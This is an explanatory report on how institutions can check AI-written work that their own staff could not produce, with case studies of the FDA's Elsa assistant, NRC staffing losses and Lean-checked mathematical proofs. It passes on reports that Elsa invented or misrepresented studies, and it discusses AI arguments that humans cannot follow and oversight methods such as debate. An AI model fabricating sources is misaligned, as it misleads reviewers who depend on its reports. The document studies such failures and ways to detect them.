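# Judging AI output when no staff can perform the task unaided

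## What does it mean to check work that nobody on staff could produce?

Regulators, courts and inspectorates spend much of their time judging technical work done by others. A drug regulator reads a manufacturer's trial results, a court weighs an expert's report, and an inspector goes through an engineer's calculations. The job is simplest when the institution employs someone who could have done the work, because that person knows where such work tends to go wrong.

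AI systems make such checking harder to arrange. They quickly write large numbers of analyses, computer programs and mathematical proofs, some of which their readers could not have produced. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes how the AI company OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once in October 2026. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Human mathematicians need to check the rest, and Eigner and colleagues think the release is too large for referees to read in any reasonable time. A regulator that depended on AI for its safety reviews would be in a similar position, but it would also have to make a decision, and it would need to know what it could still verify.

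In machine-learning research, the *generator* is whoever or whatever produces an answer, analysis or finding, and the *verifier* is whoever or whatever judges whether it is right. Either may be a person, a team, a program or an AI system. The *generator–verifier gap* is the difference between how well or efficiently the generator can do a task and how well or efficiently the verifier can check the result. Writers use the phrase for two different comparisons.

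Checking an answer can be easier or harder than producing it. John D. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed answer takes a split second. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) says checkers have this kind of advantage because producing an answer requires searching a vast space of possibilities, while judging one does not. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that fact-checking every statement in an essay might take longer than writing it.

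The other comparison is between the abilities of the party that produces the work and the party that checks it, whatever the task. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, describes arrangements in which a capable "prover" model must produce solutions that a less capable "verifier" can check. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike expects this kind of gap to widen, because AI systems take on harder tasks as they improve, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same.

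The two comparisons can give opposite results. A clerk who could never find a large number's prime factors can multiply them on a computer and know for certain that the answer is right, however much more capable the generator is. Someone who checks essays, on the other hand, can fall steadily behind an equally capable colleague who writes them. An institution is in serious trouble when the generator is more capable than the checker and its work is also harder to check than to produce.

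*Scalable oversight* refers to methods by which people could supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task in question. The term's meaning has shifted slightly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) used the term to mean making effective use of limited human supervision, while Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The earlier definition concerns a shortage of supervisors' time and the later one a shortage of their ability, and an agency can face either.

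### Short of time, short of training, short of ability

An official who reports that nobody can check a document may be describing any of three situations.

In the mildest case, staff are *short of time*. They could do each piece of the work unaided, meaning without AI help and with the time and materials the job normally allows, but the pieces arrive faster than they can handle them. Buck Shlegeris, in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that this is the central case for scalable oversight, in which people could understand any single action by an AI system if they spent long enough on it, but don't have time to do that for every action. Bodkin and colleagues likewise expect volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. They have some evidence from software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that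 AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code, and in the leading open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues analysed, output rose while reviewers left fewer comments per line. Comments are a rough measure of attention, though, since a reviewer may read carefully and write nothing.

Staff are *short of training* when they could once do the work, or could learn to with long study. A shortage of time can turn into a shortage of training. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), who found that AI help left developers learning a new programming library with weaker conceptual understanding and debugging skills, and brought no significant gain in efficiency on average. Because the participants were learners, the result applies more directly to new recruits than to experienced staff whose skills are fading. Still, if an office hands its analyses to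 AI because it is busy, after some years of hiring it may have nobody left who can do them.

When staff are *short of ability*, no study they could realistically undertake would let any of them do the work. Outside specialists may still be able to do it, or it may be beyond anyone alive. The AI system's lead can also take different forms. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) recounts that early theoretical work pictured the lead as computing power, with the AI system solving problems far too laborious for a person. The paper itself argues that the lead is more likely to lie in facts about the universe that AI systems have learned and people have not. A lead in knowledge is probably harder for a verifier to deal with. A long computation sometimes comes with a *certificate*, evidence that lets a less able checker confirm the answer, as the two primes do, but a pattern that an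 AI system picked up from millions of records may not. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI systems may come to rely on arguments that people cannot follow at all, and that errors in such arguments would be impossible to identify.

Shlegeris concedes that the distinction between lacking time and lacking ability blurs in extreme cases, since it hardly matters whether checking is expensive or impossible if checking one action would cost more than the whole project's budget. In less extreme cases the distinction matters a great deal. An agency that lacks only time can have its own staff work out the right answers to a few questions and measure the AI system's output against them, which an agency whose staff lack the ability can't do for even one question.

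"A human reviewed it" means something different when nobody on staff could have done the work. If an agency is short only of time, a competent person looked at the work, perhaps too quickly, and had a fair chance of spotting a mistake. If it is short of ability, the reviewer checked only what they were able to judge, such as the references, the sums and whether the work seemed competent. Seeming competent is poor evidence when the author is an AI. West et al. observe in *The Generative AI Paradox* that people almost always gain basic understanding before they can produce expert-level output. A fluent expert report is therefore some evidence that its human author understands the subject. Their tests on earlier language and image models found systems that could outdo humans at producing output but fell short of them on measures of understanding.

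Under British data-protection law, a decision about an individual counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks whether a person has the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter the decision before it takes effect. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the ICO's updated guidance as also requiring that the person understand the basis of the automated output. These rules concern decisions about people, not safety evaluations of products, but the test carries over well enough, and a reviewer who lacks the ability to check the work fails it on competence, whatever their authority. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, quoted in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), call it a "tautological challenge" that institutions rely on humans to monitor systems whose purpose is to improve on human performance. Requiring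 a human signature anyway may make things worse. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, warns that mandatory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot perform the check.

Bodkin and colleagues call approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless", which is too strong as a general rule. The clerk with the two primes has no idea how anyone found them, yet the clerk's approval is more reliable than most experts' opinions. One participant in the discussion under Shlegeris's essay gives a better standard, that the reviewer must know enough to tell how good the proposed answer is but need not know the best one. So it makes sense to ask whether this particular reviewer could have noticed each kind of mistake.

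### An agency with 10,000 findings

Suppose an agency that approves new products for sale receives an AI-written safety evaluation of a manufacturer's heat-resistant coating for food packaging. The evaluation contains 10,000 findings, such as how much of a substance passes into food at a given temperature, what a study showed about its effect on the liver, and how much of it a small child would swallow. Each finding could be right or wrong on its own. At an hour per finding, one reviewer working 1,600 hours a year would need more than six years to check them all. Staff could have produced some of the findings unaided, could learn to produce others, and could never have produced the rest, so the agency is short of time, training and ability.

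The evaluation may hold five kinds of error.

| Kind of error | How it might look in the coating evaluation |
|---|---|
| Invented source | A finding rests on a rat study that no laboratory ever ran. |
| Wrong calculation | The evaluation puts an adult's daily intake of a substance at 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Its own inputs give 0.001. |
| Unsuitable method | The laboratory measured how much of the substance passes into water. The packaging will hold oily food. |
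| Omission | No finding mentions a compound that forms when the coating overheats in an oven. |
| Bad judgement of weight | Forty findings of low risk all depend on a single measurement, and the summary treats them as forty separate reassurances. |

A clerk with access to a library could catch the invented source without knowing any toxicology. A real study that the AI system misreported is harder to catch, because someone has to read and understand the study. The wrong calculation is nearly as easy to catch as the invented source. With 0.02 milligrams of the substance in each kilogram of food, three kilograms of food a day and a body weight of 60 kilograms, the intake is 0.02 × 3 ÷ 60, or 0.001 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Anyone with the inputs and the formula can check this, and so can a program.

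Recalculation will not catch an unsuitable method. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the claim an author states, the artefact the software runs, and the verdict the software reports. A sound tool gives a reliable verdict about the artefact but does not show whether the artefact matches the claim. A statistics package can confirm an estimate for the data and model it received, but not that these were the data and model the author described. It is even less able to determine whether the described method suits the question. In the coating evaluation, every number from the water test may be correct, but it takes a chemist to object that some substances pass into oil far more readily than into water. If the AI system devised the method itself, perhaps nobody on staff knows when it fails.

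An omission is hard to find but often easy to confirm. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes language models trained to criticise summaries. In one example, a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the setting is a video game. Anybody with the story in front of them can confirm this criticism once they hear it, but they may not notice the omission on their own. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a study of language models, distinguishes judging an item on view from listing what ought to be there, and argues that the usual advantage of checking over producing does not extend to writing the list.

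People disagree about how much this matters. Leike offers smartphones as evidence that judging is easier than making, since buyers can tell which phone they prefer without being able to build one. The forum essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* draws the opposite lesson from consumer goods, arguing that buyers who do not know what to pay attention to never notice many of a product's flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. For the agency, the pessimistic view seems closer to the truth. A standing checklist of hazards will catch the omissions that somebody foresaw, but a reviewer who has never heard of the oven compound will not notice that it was left out.

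Every reviewer may miss an error in how the evidence is weighed. Bowkis and colleagues count combining evidence among *hard-to-supervise tasks*, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that a safety assessment of an AI system can be badly wrong even when no single piece of evidence in it is, because the pieces share assumptions and the assessors count them as independent. The coating evaluation is open to the same error. If the agency gives each of a hundred reviewers a hundred findings, all of them may correctly approve their share, and none will see that forty findings spread across those shares rely on one measurement. Noticing this takes somebody who knows how the findings in the whole document depend on one another.

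An agency in this position has three partial remedies. It can *spot-check*, examining a sample of the findings closely to infer the quality of the rest. It can order a *re-derivation*, in which someone works out a result again from the original data by a different method and compares the two. Or it can set up an *adversarial review*, which rewards someone for finding fault with the output. In one form, which researchers call *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less able judge.

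## How close are regulators to this position?

The agency with 10,000 findings is imaginary, but two American regulators now use AI in their own reviews after losing many staff. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and medical devices, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. As far as the public evidence goes, people at both could still do most of the work they give to AI if they had the time. The NRC looks closer to a shortage of training, because many of its most experienced specialists are leaving. (Since an executive order of September 2026, American agencies have written "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", as the FDA (2026) explains on its website, so the phrase implies nothing about how capable a tool is.)

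### The FDA and Elsa

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a large language model assistant. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) describes its intended uses, such as summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels, reviewing plans for clinical trials and picking sites to inspect. FDA staff did all of these jobs before Elsa existed. A reviewer who doubted one of its summaries could go back to the reports and write another, so at that point the agency was short of time rather than skill.

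Language models sometimes *hallucinate*, meaning they state falsehoods or cite sources that do not exist. Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, told a conference in June 2025 that Elsa could not do this because the system forced it to give citations when it worked on documents. He later told a reporter that Elsa couldn't hallucinate when staff used it on a library of documents that it had to cite, but that without a library it could, like any other language model. Both statements appear in RAPS's *FDA* (2025), a news report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Walsh also said that the FDA used training and pop-up messages to make staff verify Elsa's output, and that several people looked at any piece of work before it left the agency.

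A month later, three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's summary of CNN's reporting, *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one source said. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, replied that he had not heard those concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, said that CNN had taken the FDA's information out of context and led its story with disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version.

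The account from three unnamed people is not enough to establish how often Elsa made errors, or whether it was working from a document library when it invented the studies. Their complaint is still plausible, because Walsh had already conceded that Elsa could hallucinate without a library.

If the forced citations work exactly as Walsh described, reviewers could catch invented sources easily and misreported studies less easily, as with the coating evaluation, but the citations would not reveal omissions. If Elsa summarised 300 reports of side effects and left out four cases of liver failure, every citation could be correct, and the only sure way to find the gap would be to read all 300 reports. Checking for omissions would therefore take about as long as writing the summary without Elsa.

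The FDA released Elsa 4.0 in May 2026. It can analyse numerical data, draw charts and draft documents, and it works directly on HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026), a law firm's note to drug and device companies, quotes the FDA's assurance that "human subject matter experts verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". It also reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a House committee in April that more than 90 per cent of FDA reviewers use AI tools.

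Kennedy's figure measures how many people use AI, and presumably a reviewer who dictates notes to an AI tool counts the same as one who has it analyse a trial. The FDA's assurance describes a procedure, and if experts really retraced every search and analysis, the agency would lose most of the speed it advertises. Neither Hogan Lovells nor Athni gives an error rate for Elsa or a *detection rate*, the share of real errors that a checker notices.

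The FDA is well placed to measure both. It has decades of reviews that its staff finished before June 2025, so it could have Elsa redo some of them and ask experts to compare the two versions without knowing which was which. It would need to use unpublished reviews, because the model behind Elsa may have learned from the public ones. The comparison requires experts who can do the tasks unaided, and the FDA still has them.

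FDA officials said at a conference in 2026 that AI makes no regulatory decisions at the agency, though they would not rule it out for the future. But AI can affect a decision without making it. Athni gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant, who has to bring together the maker's earlier submissions, the clearances of similar devices, the clinical evidence and the reports of malfunctions. Reviewers used to search for these records in separate systems. With HALO they can query all the systems at once, but if the query misses a batch of malfunction reports, even a competent reviewer will decide on incomplete evidence.

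Inspections carry a similar risk. Makary said AI helps identify low-risk facilities for a pilot scheme of one-day inspections. A facility that the AI system wrongly rated as low-risk would get a short visit, and inspectors would be less likely to discover the mistake.

The FDA also has fewer people to do the verifying. Athni reports that the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them in May. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency still had more than 1,000 open posts in November 2026. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer among the officials behind the AI programme who have left, and quotes one specialist who finds it unclear who now governs AI across the agency. Meanwhile, the number of AI uses the FDA reported rose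 by 148 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

These shortages are documented. Athni also warns that reviewers who let Elsa do the reading may gradually lose the ability to judge evidence for themselves, but cites no measurement of this at the FDA. Shen and Tamkin's experiments with developers learning a new library give some reason to expect it among new staff. If the FDA fills its vacancies, it will have a great many new staff learning the job with Elsa at hand. FDA statisticians reanalyse companies' trial data themselves, which keeps at least that skill in use.

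### Who is leaving the NRC

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the NRC's workforce in September 2026. Its report, *Nuclear Power* (2026), puts the net loss between July 2024 and June 2026 at about 500 staff, mostly through voluntary retirement. Freedom Bunker (2026), a partisan website that defends the administration's changes at the NRC, cites the report's exact headcounts, which fell 16 per cent from 2,957 to 2,477. About 740 people left and 270 joined.

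A presentation by the NRC (2026) breaks down the departures by calendar year.

| Reason for leaving | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 4 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | 117 | 195 | 144 |
| Resignation | 57 | 160 | 31 |
| Transfer, involuntary separation or death | 75 | 32 | 7 |
| Total | 249 | 387 | 182 |

Retirements made up 47 per cent of NRC departures in 2024 and 79 per cent in the first months of 2026. People usually retire after long service, so this fits what NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026, that the losses included "many senior executives and subject matter experts", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). He said the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added 59. The NRC's table gives 569 departures between the start of 2025 and 4 April 2026. Subtracting the 59 new staff leaves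 510, so Crowell's figure may already be a net one.

In FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* (2026), Crowell says that the NRC has lost "the very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows will replace them. He warns that the agency will at some point ask its staff to do more than they are able to do.

Some of the NRC's experience has moved to the companies it regulates. Half of the stakeholders GAO interviewed had hired former NRC staff, according to Freedom Bunker. A reactor developer that hires a retired reviewer becomes better at producing applications, which the NRC is then less able to check.

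The NRC can't tell from headcounts which skills it has lost. It planned to find out with a new workforce-planning tool and an inventory of its current staff, but GAO found that the NRC had delayed the tool several times and now expects to finish it in the last three months of 2026. Until then, the NRC probably can't say precisely which of its reviews the remaining staff could do unaided.

The NRC has also made little use of its recruiting powers. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 allowed it to hire people directly, pay more flexibly and give bonuses. By July 2026 it had paid 18 staff a total of $335,000 in performance bonuses and had not used the other two powers. It hired 10 people and lost 173 between January and March 2026, according to its report on budget and staffing (NRC, 2026). Freedom Bunker notes that new hires outnumbered departures again by the spring. The lost experience will still take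 longer to replace than the headcount.

### Faster reviews with fewer people

AI is shortening licensing reviews at the NRC, according to Basia Sall, its chief data officer and deputy chief AI officer (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told a Senate hearing in May that the agency was delivering despite above-average departures because it was "working smarter, not harder" (American Nuclear Society, 2026, *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing*).

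Freedom Bunker argues that simpler procedures made NRC reviews faster without any loss, and it doesn't mention AI. The NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small modular reactor, in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. An earlier estimate was 36 months. The website also notes that the NRC had about 4,000 employees in 2010 and still took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant. NRC officials told GAO that new efficiency measures could reduce the agency's staffing needs by about 300 full-time posts, and most of the officials and stakeholders GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or delays.

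The Vogtle comparison is a fair reply to the claim that more staff automatically means quicker licensing, but it doesn't show whether the quicker reviews are as accurate. An error in a construction review may come to light only when the plant runs, or never, so 14 months without a known mistake is weak evidence of accuracy. Freedom Bunker itself reports that GAO thought it too soon to assess whether the new procedures had made up for the people who left.

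The dates alone also don't show how much AI contributed. The NRC changed its procedures and its AI tools over the same period, and its workload was unusually convenient because, as Crowell pointed out, it had been handling applications more or less one at a time. In EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency* (2026), he doubts that the pace will hold when several applications for different technologies arrive together, and he worries about having the right knowledge to review some of the advanced reactors. That would be a training shortage, and it would exist even if the NRC used no AI. His fellow commissioner Douglas Weaver answered that the agency was "fundamentally changing the way we do licensing" rather than simply trying to do the old work faster with fewer people.

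GAO had concerns about this part of the NRC's work before its September report. *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), which GAO released in July, listed the licensing of advanced reactors among three areas that needed prompt attention and noted that the NRC had implemented none of the nine priority recommendations from May 2025.

At a workshop in September 2026, Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, described her hopes for AI at the agency over the coming year. According to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, her hopes included reviewers finding relevant information faster and a newer employee easily tapping into "decades of institutional knowledge".

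An experienced reviewer who asks an AI system how the NRC has treated a certain type of valve probably remembers some of the answer and will notice if an important case is missing. A new reviewer can confirm that the cited documents exist and contain what the system attributes to them, but doesn't know the past cases well enough to notice an omission. The colleague who would have noticed may have retired. This use of AI comes closer than any other at either agency to the position of an institution that cannot check what it receives. However, Carusone was describing a goal, and neither she nor Crowell gave an example of AI misleading a new employee.

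The NRC will also rely more on technical work by other government bodies. A rule it finalised in October 2026 lets applicants for commercial reactor licences reuse test data and analysis from demonstration projects at the Departments of Energy and Defense. Nieh had told senators that if the Department of Energy tests a fuel, the NRC will look at the data but "is not going to recreate that". Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists opposed the rule, and some commenters feared that classification would make part of the data unavailable to civilians. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* (2026). It can run its own confirmatory calculations and consult an outside advisory committee, although The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets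 a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a November rule that limits what the committee reviews.

### When applicants use AI too

When drug and device companies use AI to write regulatory documents, Hogan Lovells advises them to keep records of human review, check citations, and make sure each conclusion traces back to the underlying tables so that FDA reviewers can verify it quickly. This is sensible advice that makes invented sources and wrong figures easier to catch, but it doesn't help a reviewer notice that the company ran the wrong trial.

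One nuclear industry demonstration used AI to produce 208 pages of licensing material in a day. If a reviewer needed ten minutes a page, reading it once would take about 35 hours, most of a working week, before doing any calculations or questioning the applicant. A developer could produce several such documents in that time, so even a regulator whose staff understood every page could soon run short of time.

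The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the AI industry, opposes using AI in this way. It argues that language models make plausible errors that are hard to find in a long technical text. It also objects that engineers work out how a plant could fail through the licensing process, and that the documents record that work.

The objection about process seems the stronger of the two. Better models may make fewer errors, but they would not give a developer's engineers the understanding that comes from writing the analysis. At present, a reviewer who doubts a passage can question the people who wrote it. If an AI system wrote it and the engineers only read it, the reviewer may be the first person to think hard about whether it is right, and at the NRC that reviewer is now more likely to be new to the job.

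## When is checking an answer easier than finding it?

A reviewer has to read all 208 pages of an AI-written licensing submission, but some work takes far less effort to check than to produce. An institution that can identify such work can save its reviewers for the rest. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* starts with the example of sudoku. Solving a puzzle means trying many combinations of digits, but checking a finished grid takes only 27 short checks, however hard the puzzle was, to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit once. A large social-media website takes a team of engineers years to write, but any visitor can quickly see whether it works.

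Other tasks are no easier to check than to do. To check the sum of two 900-digit numbers by hand, a person has to add them again. Following someone else's data-processing program can also take as long as writing one. An agency that gives such work to an AI system and then checks all of it by hand saves no time. It would lose time on Wei's example of an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write.

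What a checker needs depends on the task. A checker can judge a completed sudoku using only the grid and a few lines of rules. A sum has no shortcut, so the checker has to repeat the whole calculation. An essay makes claims about the world, which the checker has to compare with outside sources.

The advantage also depends on what the answer claims. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and scores solutions, and gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 smaller ones. Anyone can confirm that a proposed arrangement fits, but confirming that no smaller hexagon would work requires ruling out every other arrangement. A safety evaluation contains both kinds of claim. One good measurement can confirm that a compound passes into food, but to confirm that no other harmful compound forms, evaluators have to search through every one that might.

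Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the quality of the solution, and the checker can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. He wrote the list to predict which tasks AI systems will learn, since training requires scoring huge numbers of attempts. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. If he is right, an agency's AI system will perform best on the work that is easiest to check, and its errors may be concentrated in work that reviewers find hard to check.

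A regulator can accept slower checks than someone training an AI system. A check that takes a week is too slow for training, but it would suit the NRC very well if it settled a question about a reactor valve. The regulator cares more about whether people agree on what counts as right and whether the check's results match that standard.

### Preparing the check in advance

People can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand. Marking a competition mathematics problem is trivial with an answer key. Reading a stranger's program line by line is tedious, but someone with good test cases, each pairing an input with the correct output, can run the program and compare the results. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. Wei gives the example of a question that asks for a Dutch footballer's name. A list of famous players makes many answers quick to confirm, but a name that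 isn't on the list may belong to an obscure player.

Whoever writes an answer key must be able to do the task or have another reliable way to get the answers, so an agency has good reason to write its keys while it still employs people who can do the task. The FDA's finished reviews from before June 2025 are one such key. The NRC may have less time to write one. An engineer about to retire could spend a few months writing test cases for reactor calculations and working out the correct results by hand, and the agency could test every later AI tool against them.

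Such tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. If every test of an intake calculator uses an adult's body weight, the calculator could pass them all and still give wrong answers for infants. The agency would also have to keep the tests secret, because a developer who had them could train a system to pass them without making it better at the task. A new product, such as a coating, also has no answer key, because nobody has yet worked out whether it is safe.

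### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, the generator can do most of the preparation for checking by delivering a certificate, such as a formal proof, with its answer. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, a formal proof reduces every line of an argument to steps so basic that a computer can verify each one mechanically. One such step might be that if A implies B, and A is true, then B is true. The proof assistant Lean has a small core program that applies fixed rules to each step and accepts the proof only if every step passes. The result doesn't depend on why the author chose a step, where the argument is going, or the author's reputation or fluency.

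Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much the difficulty of checking an answer can change. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and several mathematicians began an intensive review. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that one reviewer's question exposed a critical gap two months later. Wiles needed another year to repair it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, and the proof he published in 1995 was 129 pages long.

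In August 2026, a team of AI agents running on Anthropic's model Claude wrote a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for the proof checker Lean in 11 days. It has about 13 million lines, which would take a person more than 22 years to read at ten seconds a line and 1,600 hours a year. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Lean accepted the proof, and two independent external checkers confirmed it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had started a multi-year project to do the same, said that it proves the theorem "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

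The method is also getting faster. By November, according to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic researchers said they could do the same work in 30 hours. That month the start-up Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a result that took mathematicians many years and tens of thousands of pages to prove and that no human had fully understood. Axiom says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. Independent experts told the magazine they were satisfied with the formal proofs. This is the clearest case of a checker confirming work that no staff member could have produced or even read.

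Proof-checking software like Lean can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since patched, that let a nonsensical "proof" of the theorem pass. But Lean's core checker was sound, and a careful user could have seen that the proof relied on an extra assumption.

Eigner and colleagues describe a more lasting limit, which applies to checking software in general. Lean checks the theorem as somebody wrote it in Lean, which may not be the theorem they had in mind. Suppose the formal version of Fermat's theorem accidentally covered only odd values of *a*, *b* and *c*. The proof would then be easy, because any power of an odd number is odd and two odd numbers add up to an even one, so the two sides could never be equal. Lean would accept this proof, but it would establish almost nothing about Fermat's theorem. Writing a statement that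 covers too much is less dangerous. If the statement allowed zero, then 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ would make it false, and Lean would not accept any proof of it.

Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. For Fermat's theorem, it means reading one line about whole numbers, and a comparison program confirmed that this line matched the version in Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics. Nobody has to read the 29,511 intermediate theorems in the proof, because Lean would reject the proof of a false one, and an irrelevant one could not help prove the final result.

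Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem is harder when the statement rests on many definitions or when no standard version exists. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes how the research organisation Epoch AI ran into this when it assembled 68 mathematical problems for testing AI systems. A Google project had already written 50 of the statements in Lean. Epoch had AI write the other 18 and reviewed them itself, but warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that there may be errors. An agency without the expertise could likewise run the checker on any proof but might be unable to tell whether the theorem was the right one.

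In 2026, OpenAI published more mathematical results than certificates for them. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, included a Lean certificate for each of its ten results. The October release had 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Quanta Magazine reports that about a third of the results have formal proofs, somewhat below the figure that Eigner and colleagues give.

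One of the formalised results is a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) see little room for rigging its formal statement, because it takes only nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. But they wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements across the whole release matched the original problems.

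The manuscripts without certificates need human readers to check them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew those three, leaving the 719 that Eigner and colleagues describe, and revised 14 others. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

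Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of OpenAI's results to prove correct or repairable, but he worries about the majority that Lean has not checked, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Some are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". A clerk who runs Lean on the 199-page zeta proof can therefore be more confident that its steps are valid than this colleague could be about a paper in his own field.

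Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, according to Infobae. A regulator could go further and refuse to consider certain claims without a certificate. That would suit the mathematical parts of an application, such as a claim that a reactor's control program never opens two particular valves together. But most of a safety evaluation depends on facts that a proof can't establish. Given a formula, a diet and a concentration, Lean could confirm that the intake of a substance from the coating stays below a limit for every body weight from 3 to 150 kilograms. It could not confirm that the concentration is 0.02 milligrams per kilogram of food, because that is a fact about the packaging.

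### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes a checker can ignore the reasoning and see whether the result works. A visitor can tell whether Wei's website works without reading its code. Passengers who could not design an aircraft can see that it flies, and anyone can compare yesterday's weather forecast with today's weather. This *verification by outcome* requires very little expertise, which makes it attractive to an agency whose staff lack the skills to do the task.

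Outcomes can hide faults for a long time, though. A visitor can see that the website's pages load but can't see that it stores passwords insecurely, and may find out only when somebody steals them. Other outcomes are slow to arrive. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but would take years to test on a general population.

Safety claims are often more like the diet than the website. Suppose the coating evaluation predicts at most one extra case of liver disease a year for every 100,000 consumers, and the true figure is ten. A trial sale to 10,000 people would produce about one extra case in a year. If 20 of those people would have developed liver disease anyway, nobody would notice one more. If the coating were sold to 50 million people, it would cause about 5,000 extra cases a year. That would be enough to detect, but only after people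 had suffered the harm the agency exists to prevent.

Regulators use outcomes after they have approved something. The FDA, for example, collects reports of side effects and can act on them, but only after people have taken the drug. With a reactor, waiting for the outcome could mean waiting decades for an accident that the review should have ruled out.

An agency can still look for predictions it can test early. Before a laboratory measures how much of each substance passes from the coating into hot oil, the agency could have the AI system predict the results. A technician can run that test without being able to judge the evaluation. If the predictions are badly wrong, the agency has a reason to distrust the rest of the document. Accurate predictions are evidence for the findings on migration into food, but very little evidence for the findings on the liver, where the system may be relying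 on quite different knowledge.

### Sorting the five kinds of error

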